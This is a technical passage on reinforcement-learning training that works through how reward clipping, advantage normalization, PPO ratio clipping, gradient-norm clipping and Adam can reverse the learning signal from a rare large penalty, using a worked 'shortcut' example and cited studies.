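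$$\frac1N\sum_i \tilde A_i \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_i) = \sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(N-k)}}{N},$$

which averages about +0.496 for $N = 64$. A batch with one penalty gives about -0.06. The penalty contributes $0.5 \times (-7.94)/64$, and the other samples nearly cancel.

Half the samples are shortcuts, and one shortcut in a thousand fails, so the probability of an event-free batch is $0.9995^{64}$, or about 97%. The expected normalized update is then

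$$0.9685 \times 0.496 + 0.0315 \times (-0.06) \approx +0.48.$$

The update has the wrong sign because batches without a penalty outnumber those with one by about 31 to 1, and each pushes about eight times as hard as a batch with a penalty. Subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation would have given $-0.25 \times 63/64$, or -0.246, so the division alone causes the reversal. The update at $N=64$ remains positive for any other mix of the two actions, so nothing in the advantages stops the agent from moving all the way to the shortcut.

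Larger batches help, but slowly. In a large batch with $m \ge 1$ penalties, the update is approximately

$$g_m \approx \frac{\tfrac14 - 1000\,m/N}{2000\sqrt{m/N}}.$$

Averaging over the possible numbers of penalties, including none, gives the following values.

| Samples per batch | Event-free batches | Average number of penalties | Expected normalized update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 99.6% | 0.004 | +0.46 |
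| 64 | 97% | 0.03 | +0.48 |
| 256 | 88% | 0.13 | +0.44 |
| 2048 | 36% | 1.0 | +0.17 |
| 4096 | 13% | 2.0 | +0.06 |
| 9300 | 1% | 4.7 | about 0 |
| 16,384 | 0.03% | 8.2 | -0.005 |

The sign becomes correct only at about 9300 samples per batch, when a batch contains nearly five penalties on average. One penalty per batch is not enough, because a batch without penalties pushes towards the shortcut with a force of 0.5, while batches with penalties push back with an average force of only about 0.005. The two balance when about 1% of batches contain no penalty. A larger penalty hardly changes this. Even with a penalty of a billion, the agent would need about 7700 samples per batch. If the penalty were ten times rarer and ten times larger, which leaves the shortcut just as bad on average, each batch would need more than 100,000 samples.

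Gupta (2026), in *Marginally Correct Tool Caches Can Reverse Group-Normalized Policy Updates*, calculated the same kind of reversal for a much milder gamble. One action always pays 0.9. The other pays 1 with probability 0.8 and otherwise nothing, so it is worse on average. When both actions are equally likely, the expected normalized update favours the worse action in groups of 2 to 16 samples (+0.11 for 8 samples, +0.006 for 16). It disfavours that action in groups of 32 (-0.06), which contain about three failures on average. Normalization with independent outcomes gave the wrong sign in 54 of the 540 configurations in a grid, while subtracting the mean alone gave it in none.

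All these figures assume that each sample's outcome is independent of the others. Gupta's main concern is software that runs a random tool once and reuses the result for a whole group. All the sampled shortcuts in a group then succeed or fail together, so the group contains only two reward values. Gupta proves that the expected update is then a positive factor times the difference between the probability of beating the alternative and the probability of losing to it. For the shortcut, this difference is $0.999 - 0.001 = 0.998$, the same as its expected clipped reward, and it does not depend on the size of the penalty. Increasing the group size cannot correct the sign of the update. The same would happen if parallel copies of a simulator shared the random number that decides whether the shortcut fails.

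### Why the number of reward values matters

Normalization can leave the expected direction of the update unchanged. *GradAlign* (Yang, Du and colleagues, 2026) proves this for binary rewards in GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a method for training language models without a critic. GRPO samples several answers to a prompt and normalizes their rewards within that group. The theorem assumes at least two independent answers from the current policy and ignores ratio clipping. If the expected accuracy on a prompt is strictly between 0 and 1, the expected normalized gradient is then a positive multiple of the gradient of that accuracy.

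The proof rests on the fact that two reward values allow only one direction. If $\rho$ is the probability of a correct answer, the average score of a correct answer is $\nabla \rho/\rho$ and that of an incorrect one is $-\nabla \rho/(1-\rho)$. A group of $K$ answers with $n$ correct ones therefore has the expected centered sum

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_j (r_j-\bar r)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_j)\,\Big|\,n\Big] = \frac{n(K-n)}{K\rho(1-\rho)}\,\nabla \rho.$$

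Every value of $n$ gives a nonnegative multiple of the same vector. Dividing by a positive standard deviation or averaging over $n$ changes only the multiple.

The argument extends to any two reward values, because normalization cancels a shift or a change of units. Suppose the safe action in the shortcut example also gave a reward of +1, so that the only rewards were +1 and -2000. All samples in an event-free batch would then have the same reward, and the update would be zero. The rare batches with penalties would determine the direction, and the expected update at $N=64$ would be about -0.002. This is much smaller than the true gradient of -0.50 but has the same sign. The cap on the penalty therefore only weakens the signal. The sign reverses when event-free batches also contain small reward differences that favour the shortcut and dividing by the standard deviation enlarges them.

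With three reward values, the direction can change even if every action has a certain outcome. Yang and colleagues consider three equally likely actions with rewards 0, 1 and 3. The true gradient on the three logits, the numbers from which the policy computes its probabilities, and the expected normalized gradient for groups of two are

$$\nabla J = \tfrac19(-4,\,-1,\,5), \qquad \mathbb{E}[\hat g_{\text{norm}}] = \tfrac19(-2,\,0,\,2).$$

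The true gradient makes the middle action less likely because its reward is below the average of 4/3. The normalized gradient doesn't change that action's logit, because its reward is higher than that of one alternative and lower than that of the other. Normalization therefore distorts the update, but the update still raises expected reward.

In the extreme case of groups of two, normalization keeps only the sign of the reward difference, as Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) note in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*. For the agent that picks each action half the time, the expected update is $0.25 \times 0.998 = +0.2495$, which is exactly the policy gradient for rewards clipped to between -1 and 1.

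The binary-reward theorem also applies to only one prompt at a time. Normalization enlarges some prompts' gradients more than others', so the direction of the combined gradient over a training set can still change. Bay and Yearick show that in large groups, an improvement on a prompt with success probability $\rho$ gets a weight of $1/\sqrt{\rho(1-\rho)}$. This weight is about 4.6 for a prompt the model solves 5% or 95% of the time and 2 for one it solves half the time.

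### Minibatches and whole rollouts

Normalizing each minibatch separately, as the official PPO code does, makes the problem worse. For example, a rollout (a whole batch) of 2048 samples with exactly one penalty can be split into 32 minibatches of 64. When these are normalized separately, 31 of them push towards the shortcut with about 0.496 each and one pushes away with 0.06, so the average update is +0.48. Normalizing the whole rollout once instead divides every sample by about 44, and the average update becomes about -0.005, which points away from the shortcut.

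*SeeUPO* (2026) gives the general reason, which is that normalizing every sample in a batch with the same mean and standard deviation does not change which policy maximizes the objective for that batch. Group normalization can change it because its factors vary from prompt to prompt. Normalizing minibatches separately has a similar defect, since each has its own factor. But the argument holds for only one batch at a time. About 36% of rollouts of 2048 samples contain no penalty, and the code divides those by 0.5, so the expected update is +0.17 even with whole-rollout normalization.

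More data per rollout can correct the update under whole-rollout normalization, but not under minibatch normalization. With the default settings of Stable-Baselines3, eight copies of the environment would provide 16,384 samples per rollout. If these samples were independent, the whole-rollout update would be -0.005. With minibatches still at 64 samples, the separately normalized update would stay at +0.48 regardless of the number of copies. In longer tasks, neighbouring steps are not independent, so the number of separate penalties is a better guide than the number of steps to whether a rollout has enough data.

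The statistics of small minibatches are also poor estimates. Over many samples, the standard deviation in the shortcut example is about 44.7, but a minibatch of 64 nearly always gives either 0.5 or about 248. *How to Train PointGoal Navigation Agents on a (Sample and Compute) Budget* (2020) found that normalizing advantages hurt its navigation agents. It proposed that dividing by a small standard deviation causes gradient spikes early in training, and that poorly estimated minibatch statistics may lead to divergence later.

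Minibatch normalization is less of a problem when the minibatches are large. *Magistral* (2025) used it to train a language model because group normalization gives extra weight to easy and hard questions, whose rewards vary little. In its tests of minibatch size, which used batches of 8192 answers, performance was worse with more than two minibatches per batch. With two, each minibatch has about 4000 answers and would nearly always contain a failure that occurs once in a thousand answers.

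### Small failures raised to the same cap

Normalization also magnifies the penalties for minor failures. If 63 samples in a minibatch have an advantage of 0 and one has -0.01, that one becomes -7.94, just as it would if it were -2,000,000. If an engineer assigns -0.01 to a harmless slip and -2000 to a catastrophe, the normalized advantages reflect that difference only when both occur in the same minibatch.

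For right-or-wrong rewards, *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the formula. In a group of $N$ answers with $k$ correct ones,

$$\tilde A_{\text{correct}} = \sqrt{\frac{N-k}{k}}, \qquad \tilde A_{\text{wrong}} = -\sqrt{\frac{k}{N-k}}.$$

A single wrong answer in a group of $N$ gets an advantage of $-\sqrt{N-1}$. In a group of 8, that is -2.65, while each of the seven correct answers gets +0.38. *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (2026) describes how, as accuracy approaches 1 during training, correct answers receive almost no signal and the few remaining failures receive ever larger negative advantages. This is partly useful for correcting rare failures, since each one counts for more than an ordinary answer. But the extra weight depends on how unusual the failure is within its group, not on how much harm it did.

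The same applies to a rare success. *TRiMS* (2026) trained a model to give shorter answers by cutting off long ones, which left some groups with only one correct answer. To stop these groups from dominating, it subtracted the group's mean but divided by the standard deviation of the whole batch. Graded rewards can show the effect of dividing by the group's standard deviation even when no reward is rare. As *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) points out, rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 describe a much larger difference in quality than 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. Normalizing each set by its own mean and standard deviation turns both into -1.22, 0 and +1.22, apart from the effect of $\varepsilon$.

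Lowering the coefficient of a small reward does not help either. Wang rewarded a language-model agent for predicting what it would observe next, and scaled this reward by a small coefficient $\lambda$. When every attempt in a group fails at the actual task, the task reward is the same for all of them. If the prediction rewards $\lambda s_i$ then account for most of the remaining variation, the normalized advantage is

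$$\frac{\lambda s_i - \lambda\bar s}{\lambda\sigma_s} = \frac{s_i - \bar s}{\sigma_s},$$

and the coefficient cancels. Wang measured advantages of about 7 to 9 at three coefficients spanning a factor of ten, and blames this amplification for collapsed training runs. Values that high were possible because the code pooled up to 200 steps per group, for which the bound is about 14. In a group of four it would have been 1.5. The amplification stops only when the differences are so small that $\varepsilon$, here one millionth, dominates the denominator.

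*Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) objects to both subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. Near the end of training the critic's remaining errors are small, and the division enlarges them. Subtracting the mean also turns a positive advantage negative if it is below the batch average. In the shortcut example with an accurate critic, the safe action has an advantage of +0.5 and a successful shortcut has +1.5. In an event-free batch with equal numbers of both, the mean is +1.0, and normalization turns the two values into -1 and +1. The safe samples then push the policy away from the safe action, although it did better than the critic expected. The batch would be misleading even without the subtraction, because the original advantages also favour the shortcut when the penalty is missing.

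### Running statistics and Pop-Art

Normalization can avoid abrupt changes of scale by remembering earlier data. Pop-Art, the method that *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* proposes, does this for the targets of a value network. It keeps running estimates of their mean $\mu$ and second moment $\nu$, and updates them with each new target $Y_t$:

$$\mu_t = (1-\beta)\mu_{t-1} + \beta Y_t, \qquad \nu_t = (1-\beta)\nu_{t-1} + \beta Y_t^2, \qquad \sigma_t^2 = \nu_t - \mu_t^2.$$

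The network learns to predict the normalized target $(Y_t-\mu_t)/\sigma_t$. To get a value in the original units, the code multiplies the network's output by $\sigma_t$ and adds $\mu_t$.

A change in $\mu$ or $\sigma$ would by itself alter every prediction, including those that were already correct. Pop-Art prevents this by adjusting the weights $w$ and bias $b$ of the last layer at the same moment:

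$$w_{\text{new}} = \frac{\sigma}{\sigma_{\text{new}}}\,w, \qquad b_{\text{new}} = \frac{\sigma b + \mu - \mu_{\text{new}}}{\sigma_{\text{new}}}.$$

Substituting these into $\sigma_{\text{new}}(w_{\text{new}}h + b_{\text{new}}) + \mu_{\text{new}}$, where $h$ is the output of the layers below, gives back $\sigma(wh+b)+\mu$, so the predictions are unchanged for every input. The ordinary learning step comes after this adjustment.

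The statistics change before the learning step, so a large target enlarges its own denominator, as it does in a batch. The paper's Proposition 2 gives the resulting bound. From the update rules,

$$Y_t - \mu_t = (1-\beta)(Y_t - \mu_{t-1}), \qquad \sigma_t^2 = (1-\beta)\big[\sigma_{t-1}^2 + \beta(Y_t-\mu_{t-1})^2\big].$$

Dropping $\sigma_{t-1}^2$, which cannot be negative, leaves a lower limit on $\sigma_t^2$, and dividing gives

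$$\left|\frac{Y_t-\mu_t}{\sigma_t}\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{1-\beta}{\beta}}.$$

With a step size $\beta$ of 0.0001, normalized targets stay between −100 and 100, whatever the environment produces. The square-root bound for a batch of $1/\beta = 10{,}000$ samples is also 100.

In the shortcut example, the first penalty comes after many ordinary rewards of 0 and 1. It raises the standard deviation from 0.5 to about 20, so the normalized target is just under 100 in size. With the old standard deviation, the target would have been about 4000.

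The network can still learn the true value despite this bound. Normalization divides the last layer's error by $\sigma$, but converting the resulting correction back to the original units multiplies it by $\sigma$. The last layer's prediction therefore moves in proportion to the full error, as it would without normalization, and the estimate for the shortcut still settles at the true mean.

*Learning values across many orders of magnitude* proves that Pop-Art is equivalent to training an unnormalized network with the updates divided by $\sigma^2$ in every layer except the last. A penalty does lose some influence in those lower layers, because it raises $\sigma^2$. If the agent in the shortcut example has long taken both actions equally often, a penalty typically raises $\sigma^2$ from about 2000 to about 2400, so its update there is about a sixth smaller than it would be at the old scale.

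Pop-Art normalizes value targets, but one could divide policy advantages by the same kind of running scale. Once the statistics have settled, the code would divide ordinary advantages by about 45 and penalties by about 49. The contributions calculated earlier for the unnormalized gradient, +0.25 from ordinary outcomes and -0.50 from penalties, would then give

$$\frac{0.25}{45} - \frac{0.50}{49} \approx -0.005.$$

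The sign is right even with minibatches of 64, because an event-free minibatch no longer has its own small denominator. Before the first penalty, though, the scale is still 0.5 and the agent learns to prefer the shortcut. The long memory also matters, because with $\beta = 0.0001$ the weight of a past event takes about 7000 samples to halve, and this agent would meet three or four more penalties in that time.

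*Learning values across many orders of magnitude* tests Pop-Art on a regression task with rare large targets. A small network learns to convert binary numbers to decimal. Most are below 1024, but every thousandth example is 65,535. Plain gradient descent needed a small learning rate to stay stable on these examples, so it learned the common ones slowly. Adaptive scaling alone allowed a rate ten times higher, but each large target disrupted the predictions for small inputs. Pop-Art avoided this disruption at the higher rate, and it worked best with $\beta \approx 0.32$, which keeps normalized targets between about −1.5 and 1.5. In this test, the large target always comes with the same recognizable input, so unlike with the shortcut, the network never has to average it with ordinary outcomes.

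The paper's appendix also describes a scale based on percentiles, chosen so that, for example, 99% of targets fall between -1 and 1. In the shortcut example, penalties make up only one sample in two thousand, too few to affect this scale. It would remain 0.5, and the penalty would be about -4000 after scaling. Scaling by percentiles removes the distortion between batches, but it also removes the limit on the size of an update.

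## How ratio clipping, gradient clipping and Adam limit the response to one event

Normalization changes the advantage assigned to each sampled action. Ratio clipping, gradient-norm clipping and Adam then limit how much that advantage can affect an update. They would limit the effect of a rare large penalty even if the earlier stages left its advantage at full size. Gradient-norm clipping and Adam can also each reverse the direction of learning on its own.

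### The PPO objective case by case

Write $w_t(\theta)$ for the probability ratio, the probability of a sampled action under the updated policy divided by its probability when the agent took it. The objective that Schulman and colleagues propose for PPO is

$$L(\theta) = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\Big[\min\big(w_t(\theta)\hat A_t,\ \operatorname{clip}(w_t(\theta),\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)\Big],$$

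with $\epsilon$ usually 0.2. While the ratio is between 0.8 and 1.2, the two terms are equal and each sample contributes the gradient $w_t \hat A_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$. Outside that band, the result depends on the sign of the advantage.

| Advantage | Ratio below 0.8 | Ratio above 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Full gradient, makes the action more likely | No gradient |
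| Negative | No gradient | Full gradient, makes the action less likely |

Taking the smaller term makes the objective pessimistic, because it caps the gain from moving an action's probability in the desired direction but not the loss from moving it the wrong way. A penalized action therefore stops contributing to the gradient once its probability has fallen by 20%, whether its advantage is -2 or -2,000,000.

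On the first gradient step after the agent collects a new batch of data, every ratio is exactly 1, so ratio clipping has no effect. Lambert says one to four steps per batch are common in language-model training, and with a single step ratio clipping never applies.

Even on later steps, the ratio can leave the band. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the clip as removing the incentive to leave the band, which only approximates a limit on policy change. Suppose the agent that takes the shortcut half the time learns by plain gradient ascent, with a learning rate of 0.1 and unnormalized advantages. A minibatch of 64 with one penalty gives a gradient of about -15.4 on the log-odds. One step then cuts the shortcut's probability from 50% to about 18%, a ratio of 0.35.

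After that step, the failed shortcut has no gradient because its ratio is below 0.8. The safe samples have none either, because their advantage is positive and their ratio is above 1.2. Only the successful shortcuts still contribute a gradient, which raises the shortcut's probability back towards 40%, the edge of the band.

### The contest between batches

If the optimizer makes enough passes over each batch to reach the edge of the band, a batch with a penalty multiplies the shortcut's probability by about 0.8, and an event-free batch multiplies it by about 1.2. The size of the penalty no longer matters once it is large enough to decide the direction of its own batch. What matters is the fraction $f$ of batches that contain one. The probability stays level on a logarithmic scale when

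$$(1-f)\ln 1.2 + f \ln 0.8 = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad f \approx 0.45.$$

The clipping band is measured from the policy that collected the whole rollout, so the relevant batch is the rollout, not the minibatch. With 2048 samples per rollout and the shortcut taken half the time, 64% of rollouts contain a penalty, and the shortcut becomes less likely. As the agent takes it less often, penalties also become rarer. The pushes toward and away from the shortcut balance when the agent takes it about 29% of the time, although the best policy never takes it. If the penalty were ten times rarer and ten times larger, fewer than 20% of rollouts would contain one even if the agent always took the shortcut, and training would favor the shortcut.

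Once the shortcut's probability exceeds $1/1.2$, or about 83%, it cannot rise by another 20%. The upper limit then never applies to successful shortcuts, but the lower limit still applies to failed ones.

Some newer methods for language models avoid this cutoff. Lambert describes clipped importance sampling policy optimization (CISPO), which clips the ratio but uses it only as a fixed weight on the gradient. Every sampled token (a unit of text) therefore keeps a gradient proportional to its advantage. If a penalized action's ratio had fallen below the band, its gradient would still be weighted by the band's lower edge, so the size of the penalty would still affect the update.

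### Dual-clip PPO and old data

Standard PPO sets no limit when the advantage is negative and the ratio is high. The gradient even grows with the ratio. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Complex Control in MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, met this problem while training an agent for the game *Honor of Kings*. Their system gathered data from many versions of the policy, so an action could have become far more likely since the agent took it. They added a floor for negative advantages:

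$$\max\Big(\min\big(w_t\hat A_t,\ \operatorname{clip}(w_t,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\hat A_t\big),\ c\,\hat A_t\Big), \qquad c = 3.$$

With dual-clip PPO, the gradient for a negative advantage is zero above a ratio of 3 as well as below 0.8. This can remove the penalty's gradient when the policy has become much more likely to take the penalized action. Suppose an old copy of the policy took the shortcut 10% of the time and hit the penalty, while the current policy takes it 50% of the time. The ratio is 5. Standard PPO would push against the shortcut five times as hard as at a ratio of 1, but in dual-clip PPO the sample contributes no gradient.

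Ye and colleagues' agent won 2096 of 2100 public matches, so an agent trained with the extra clip can play very well. Their ablations tested other parts of the system, though, and the reward for being killed was only -1, so the results don't show how dual-clip handles rare large penalties.

Old data also triggers the ordinary lower limit too early. If the shortcut's probability has already fallen by more than 20% since the agent collected a sample, standard clipping discards the penalty before the first gradient step. *AsyncWebRL* (Bai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in a system that trains web-browsing agents while data collection continues. The system factors the ratio into the change before the current update and the change during it, and centers the clipping band on the policy at the start of the update. This roughly halved the rate of clipping. The system also uses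 a dual-clip rule for negative advantages.

### Clipping changes how varied the policy is

The two sides of the clipping band also affect entropy, a measure of how evenly a policy spreads its probability over actions. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) found in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* that clip-low, the limit on negative advantages, raises entropy, while clip-high, the limit on positive advantages, lowers it.

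To separate the effect of clipping from that of learning, they first trained language models on random rewards. With both limits at 0.2, clip-high had the stronger effect and entropy fell, although the rewards carried no information. The explanation is that a language model often puts most of its probability on one token. In one model before training, one token had a probability of at least 0.9 in 78% of the states examined. Such a token cannot reach a ratio of 1.2, while an unlikely token reaches it easily. Clip-high therefore limits increases in probability only for unlikely tokens, while clip-low keeps their probability from being pushed down further.

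The theorems cover simplified updates, so Park and colleagues also tested one real training step with AdamW, a variant of Adam. They made four copies of the same model and optimizer state and changed only the clipping. Both effects kept their signs, at about +0.0005 for clip-low alone and -0.0016 for clip-high alone.

With rare penalties, an agent can therefore become more fixed in a strong habit without being rewarded for it. Removing clip-low would let a penalty affect the policy for longer, but it also lowers entropy. The share of mathematics problems solved at least once in 32 attempts was 53.5% with both limits, 58.5% without clip-high and 50.2% without clip-low. The drop without clip-low is within the spread between the three training runs, so it is uncertain whether removing clip-low reduces the share solved. The rewards only marked answers right or wrong, so the trade-off may differ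 when one failure is far worse than the others.

### Gradient-norm clipping

After computing the gradient $g$ of a minibatch, most code applies

$$g \leftarrow g \cdot \min\!\left(1, \frac{c}{\lVert g \rVert}\right),$$

where $\lVert g\rVert$ is the length of the gradient vector over all parameters and $c$ is the limit, here 0.5. The direction of the vector stays the same, so within a minibatch the penalty still outweighs the other samples. But under plain gradient ascent, a catastrophic minibatch can move the parameters no further than any other minibatch that reaches the limit.

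In the shortcut example with unnormalized advantages and minibatches of 64, an event-free minibatch has an average gradient of +0.25, which is below the limit. A minibatch with a penalty has a gradient of -15.4, which becomes -0.5. The average update is then

$$0.9685 \times 0.25 - 0.0315 \times 0.5 \approx +0.23,$$

compared with -0.25 before clipping. Gradient-norm clipping alone therefore makes the agent learn the shortcut. The sign becomes correct once a third of the minibatches contain a penalty, which takes about 810 samples per minibatch.

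Gradient clipping can weaken the penalty's effect on the policy even more when one gradient covers both the policy and the critic. Schulman and colleagues add the critic's squared error to the policy objective when the two share parameters. Suppose the code gives that error a weight of one half and clips the combined gradient to a length of 0.5. With normalized advantages, the minibatch with a penalty has a policy gradient of only -0.06, but the critic's raw prediction error produces a gradient of about 30 on its output bias alone. Clipping therefore multiplies the whole gradient by about 1/60. This reduces the policy gradient to -0.001, so the policy learns almost nothing from the penalty because the critic's error was so large.

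### Adam's response to a spike

Adam replaces the gradient with a ratio of two running averages. For each parameter, with gradient $g_t$ and learning rate $\alpha$, it computes

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)g_t^2, \qquad \Delta_t = \alpha\,\frac{m_t}{\sqrt{v_t}+\varepsilon}.$$

The defaults in Kingma and Ba's paper are $\beta_1 = 0.9$, $\beta_2 = 0.999$ and $\varepsilon = 10^{-8}$. A correction for starting both averages at zero matters only early in training. Multiplying every gradient by the same constant changes $m_t$ and $\sqrt{v_t}$ by the same factor, so the step stays the same apart from the effect of $\varepsilon$.

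Now suppose a parameter has had gradients near zero for a long time and then receives one gradient of size $G$, followed by more near zero. The movement $j$ steps later is

$$\frac{\Delta_j}{\alpha} = \frac{0.1 \times 0.9^{\,j}\, G}{\sqrt{0.001 \times 0.999^{\,j}}\;G} \approx 3.16 \times 0.9005^{\,j}.$$

$G$ cancels, so the first step is about 3.16 learning rates, the upper bound that Kingma and Ba derive for an isolated gradient. The first step and all later ones add up to $3.16/0.0995$, or about 32 learning rates. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) proves more generally that when gradients are sparse, Adam's total movement between one nonzero gradient and the next stays bounded.

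The size of the spike does matter afterwards, because the enlarged $v_t$ shrinks the steps that ordinary gradients cause. The average forgets 0.1% of the spike per step, so the slowdown lasts for a time that grows with the logarithm of $G$. If the spike is $R$ times as large as the ordinary gradients, and these all have size 1 and the same sign, the movement they lose is equivalent to about

$$2000\,\ln\!\left(\frac{1+\sqrt{1+R^2/1000}}{2}\right)$$

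ordinary steps.

| Spike relative to ordinary gradients | Total movement from the spike, in learning rates | Size of an ordinary step just after the spike | Ordinary steps lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 95% | 50 |
| 100 | 30 | 30% | 1500 |
| 1000 | 32 | 3% | 5600 |
| 1,000,000 | 32 | 0.003% | 19,300 |

Each ordinary step would have moved the parameter by about one learning rate, so a large penalty acts mainly by pausing ordinary learning and only slightly by pushing the parameter the other way. During the pause, the agent is slower to learn not only the shortcut but also everything else that depends on the same parameter.

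The frequency of penalties determines whether Adam ends up moving in the right direction. Suppose a penalty arrives every $T$ steps and that its gradient is twice the sum of the ordinary gradients in between, as in the shortcut example. After each penalty, ordinary steps grow in proportion to $e^{t/2000}$ as $\sqrt{v_t}$ decays. Adding them up and comparing the total with the penalty's own push, the direction is correct while

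$$e^{T/2000} - 1 < \frac{T}{1000},$$

that is, for $T$ up to about 2500 steps. If penalties arrive at random times, the long gaps favour the shortcut, and the average interval must be below about 1000 steps.

With minibatches of 64 and the shortcut taken half the time, a penalty arrives about every 32 steps. Adam alone therefore preserves the sign in the shortcut example, but the average movement away from the shortcut is slow, at 0.09 learning rates per step. If penalties were rarer but enlarged to keep the shortcut equally bad, Adam would reverse the sign only when they were rarer than about one in 32,000 shortcuts. That margin depends on $\beta_2$. *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited* (Heilman and Mohanty, 2026) quotes a value of 0.95 for the language models GPT-3, Llama 2 and DeepSeek-V3. At 0.95, Adam's average of squared gradients reaches back about 20 steps instead of 1000, so penalties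 would have to arrive dozens of times as often to preserve the sign.

### Rare large gradients that lose to frequent small ones

Reddi, Kale and Kumar (2018) proved in *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond* that this reversal can be permanent. Their simplest example has one parameter $x$ between -1 and 1 and a linear loss that repeats every three steps. The slope is $C > 2$ on one step and -1 on the other two. The slopes add up to $C - 2 > 0$ over a cycle, so $x = -1$ minimizes the total loss.

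Suppose $\beta_1 = 0$, $\beta_2 = 1/(1+C^2)$, $C$ is large and the learning rate is fixed. Adam's update on the steep line lowers $x$ by about one learning rate, because Adam divides the gradient $C$ by roughly $C$. The updates on the next two lines raise $x$ by about 0.7 and 1 learning rates. So $x$ rises by about 0.7 learning rates per cycle and ends at +1, the worst point in the range.

Those settings are unusual, but Reddi and colleagues extend the result to any constant $\beta_1 < \sqrt{\beta_2}$, which includes the defaults. They also give a random version, in which the slope is $C$ with probability $(1+\delta)/(C+1)$ and -1 otherwise. The average slope is $\delta$, a small positive number, but for large enough $C$ Adam still moves in the wrong direction on average. Like the shortcut, this is a gamble that combines frequent small gains with a rare large loss.

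*AdaShift* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) traces the failure to the correlation between a gradient and $v_t$: a large gradient enlarges $v_t$ and thereby shrinks its own step. The paper defines a gradient's net update as its total influence on all later steps, and proves that in these examples the rare large gradient has the least influence per unit of size. Advantage normalization has the same defect, because a large advantage increases the standard deviation it is divided by.

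In the counterexamples of Reddi and colleagues, $C$ has to grow as the two decay rates approach 1. Heilman and Mohanty removed that requirement and the restriction on $\beta_1$. For every fixed pair of decay rates below 1, a cycle with slopes of $2+\delta$, -1 and -1 sends Adam to the wrong end if $\delta$ is small enough. They also prove that Adam fails in a random version and that AdamW and Muon fail in the repeating cycle. However, these examples work because the gamble is almost fair. In the shortcut example, the penalty is twice the break-even size, so the outcome depends on how often the penalty occurs.

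The positive results hold when the settings are chosen after the problem is fixed. *Adam Converges Without Any Modification On Update Rules* (2026) shows that on a fixed problem, Adam converges if $\beta_2$ is large enough and can diverge if it is small. The region of divergence grows with the number of minibatches in the dataset. This fits the calculation above, in which Adam needs a longer memory when the decisive minibatch is rarer. Heilman and Mohanty find gaps in the proof of divergence but consider them fixable. At the other extreme, *On the Principles Behind Neural Network Optimizers* (2026) notes that setting both decay rates to zero turns Adam into sign descent. Each step then depends only on the sign of the gradient, so the more frequent sign determines which way a parameter moves over many steps.

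Heavy-tailed gradients, which take extreme values far more often than normally distributed ones, are a separate case. *The Convergence Behavior of Adam under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (Pang, 2026) gives the first convergence guarantee for plain Adam under such noise, though the rate is slower than the best possible. *On the Convergence of Vanilla Adam under Heavy-Tailed Noise and Index Sampling* (2026) also examines Adam's convergence without gradient clipping, a technique that helps ordinary gradient descent handle heavy tails. Such guarantees concern long-run behaviour and don't ensure that a given run with default settings has encountered enough penalties.

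Adam can also bias the critic. According to *Adam symmetry theorem* (2025), if the data are not symmetrically distributed, Adam with fixed decay rates does not converge to the true minimum on a class of simple quadratic problems. Estimating the shortcut's value by squared error is a problem of this kind, and outcomes of +1 and -2000 are very asymmetric. By the calculation above, the error is only a few percent with default settings and a penalty every few dozen steps. If Adam kept no memory of past gradients, the estimate would move to the median, +1, as it nearly does under error clipping.

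Two modified optimizers address the correlation. Reddi and colleagues propose AMSGrad, which uses the largest $v_t$ so far in the denominator, so ordinary steps that a penalty has shrunk stay small. Zhou and colleagues object that one large gradient then slows training permanently. Their method, AdaShift, computes $v_t$ from gradients several steps old. A new penalty therefore doesn't shrink its own step, so a first penalty of 2000 can cause a very large update.

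### The shortcut example through all stages

The following table applies the stages in order to the agent that takes the shortcut half the time. It assumes minibatches of 64, an accurate critic and a policy gradient clipped separately from the critic's. Each entry is the average update to the shortcut's log-odds after that row's stage, so a negative entry correctly makes the shortcut less likely. Advantage estimation has no row because it loses none of the signal when the critic is accurate and the penalty arrives immediately. The last row gives the update per step as a multiple of the learning rate, after Adam's averages have settled.

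| Stage | All stages on | Reward clipping off | Reward clipping and normalization off | Only ratio clipping and Adam on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original rewards | -0.25 | -0.25 | -0.25 | -0.25 |
| Reward clipping | +0.25 | -0.25 | -0.25 | -0.25 |
| Advantage normalization | +0.49 | +0.48 | -0.25 | -0.25 |
| Ratio clipping, first step | +0.49 | +0.48 | -0.25 | -0.25 |
| Gradient-norm clipping at 0.5 | +0.49 | +0.48 | +0.23 | -0.25 |
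| Adam | +1.00 | +0.98 | +0.84 | -0.09 |

Turning off reward clipping alone changes almost nothing, because normalization then reverses the sign. If normalization is also off, gradient-norm clipping reverses the sign. An engineer who removes these stages one at a time could wrongly conclude that none of them causes the reversal.

The loss from reward clipping is final unless the code has stored the original rewards.

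Normalization preserves the relative spacing of advantages within a minibatch, so it is reversible in principle. Multiplying each minibatch's gradient by the standard deviation of its advantages, about 248 with a penalty and 0.5 without, would restore the correct average gradient. Gradient-norm clipping is also reversible if the code stores each gradient's original norm. Standard code does neither, and Adam can't compensate because it divides the gradients from minibatches with and without a penalty by nearly the same running average.

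Ratio clipping discards part of the penalty's signal for the current rollout, but the next rollout starts with a new clipping band, so a second penalty can lower the shortcut's probability by another 20%. Whether this happens in time depends on how often penalties occur.

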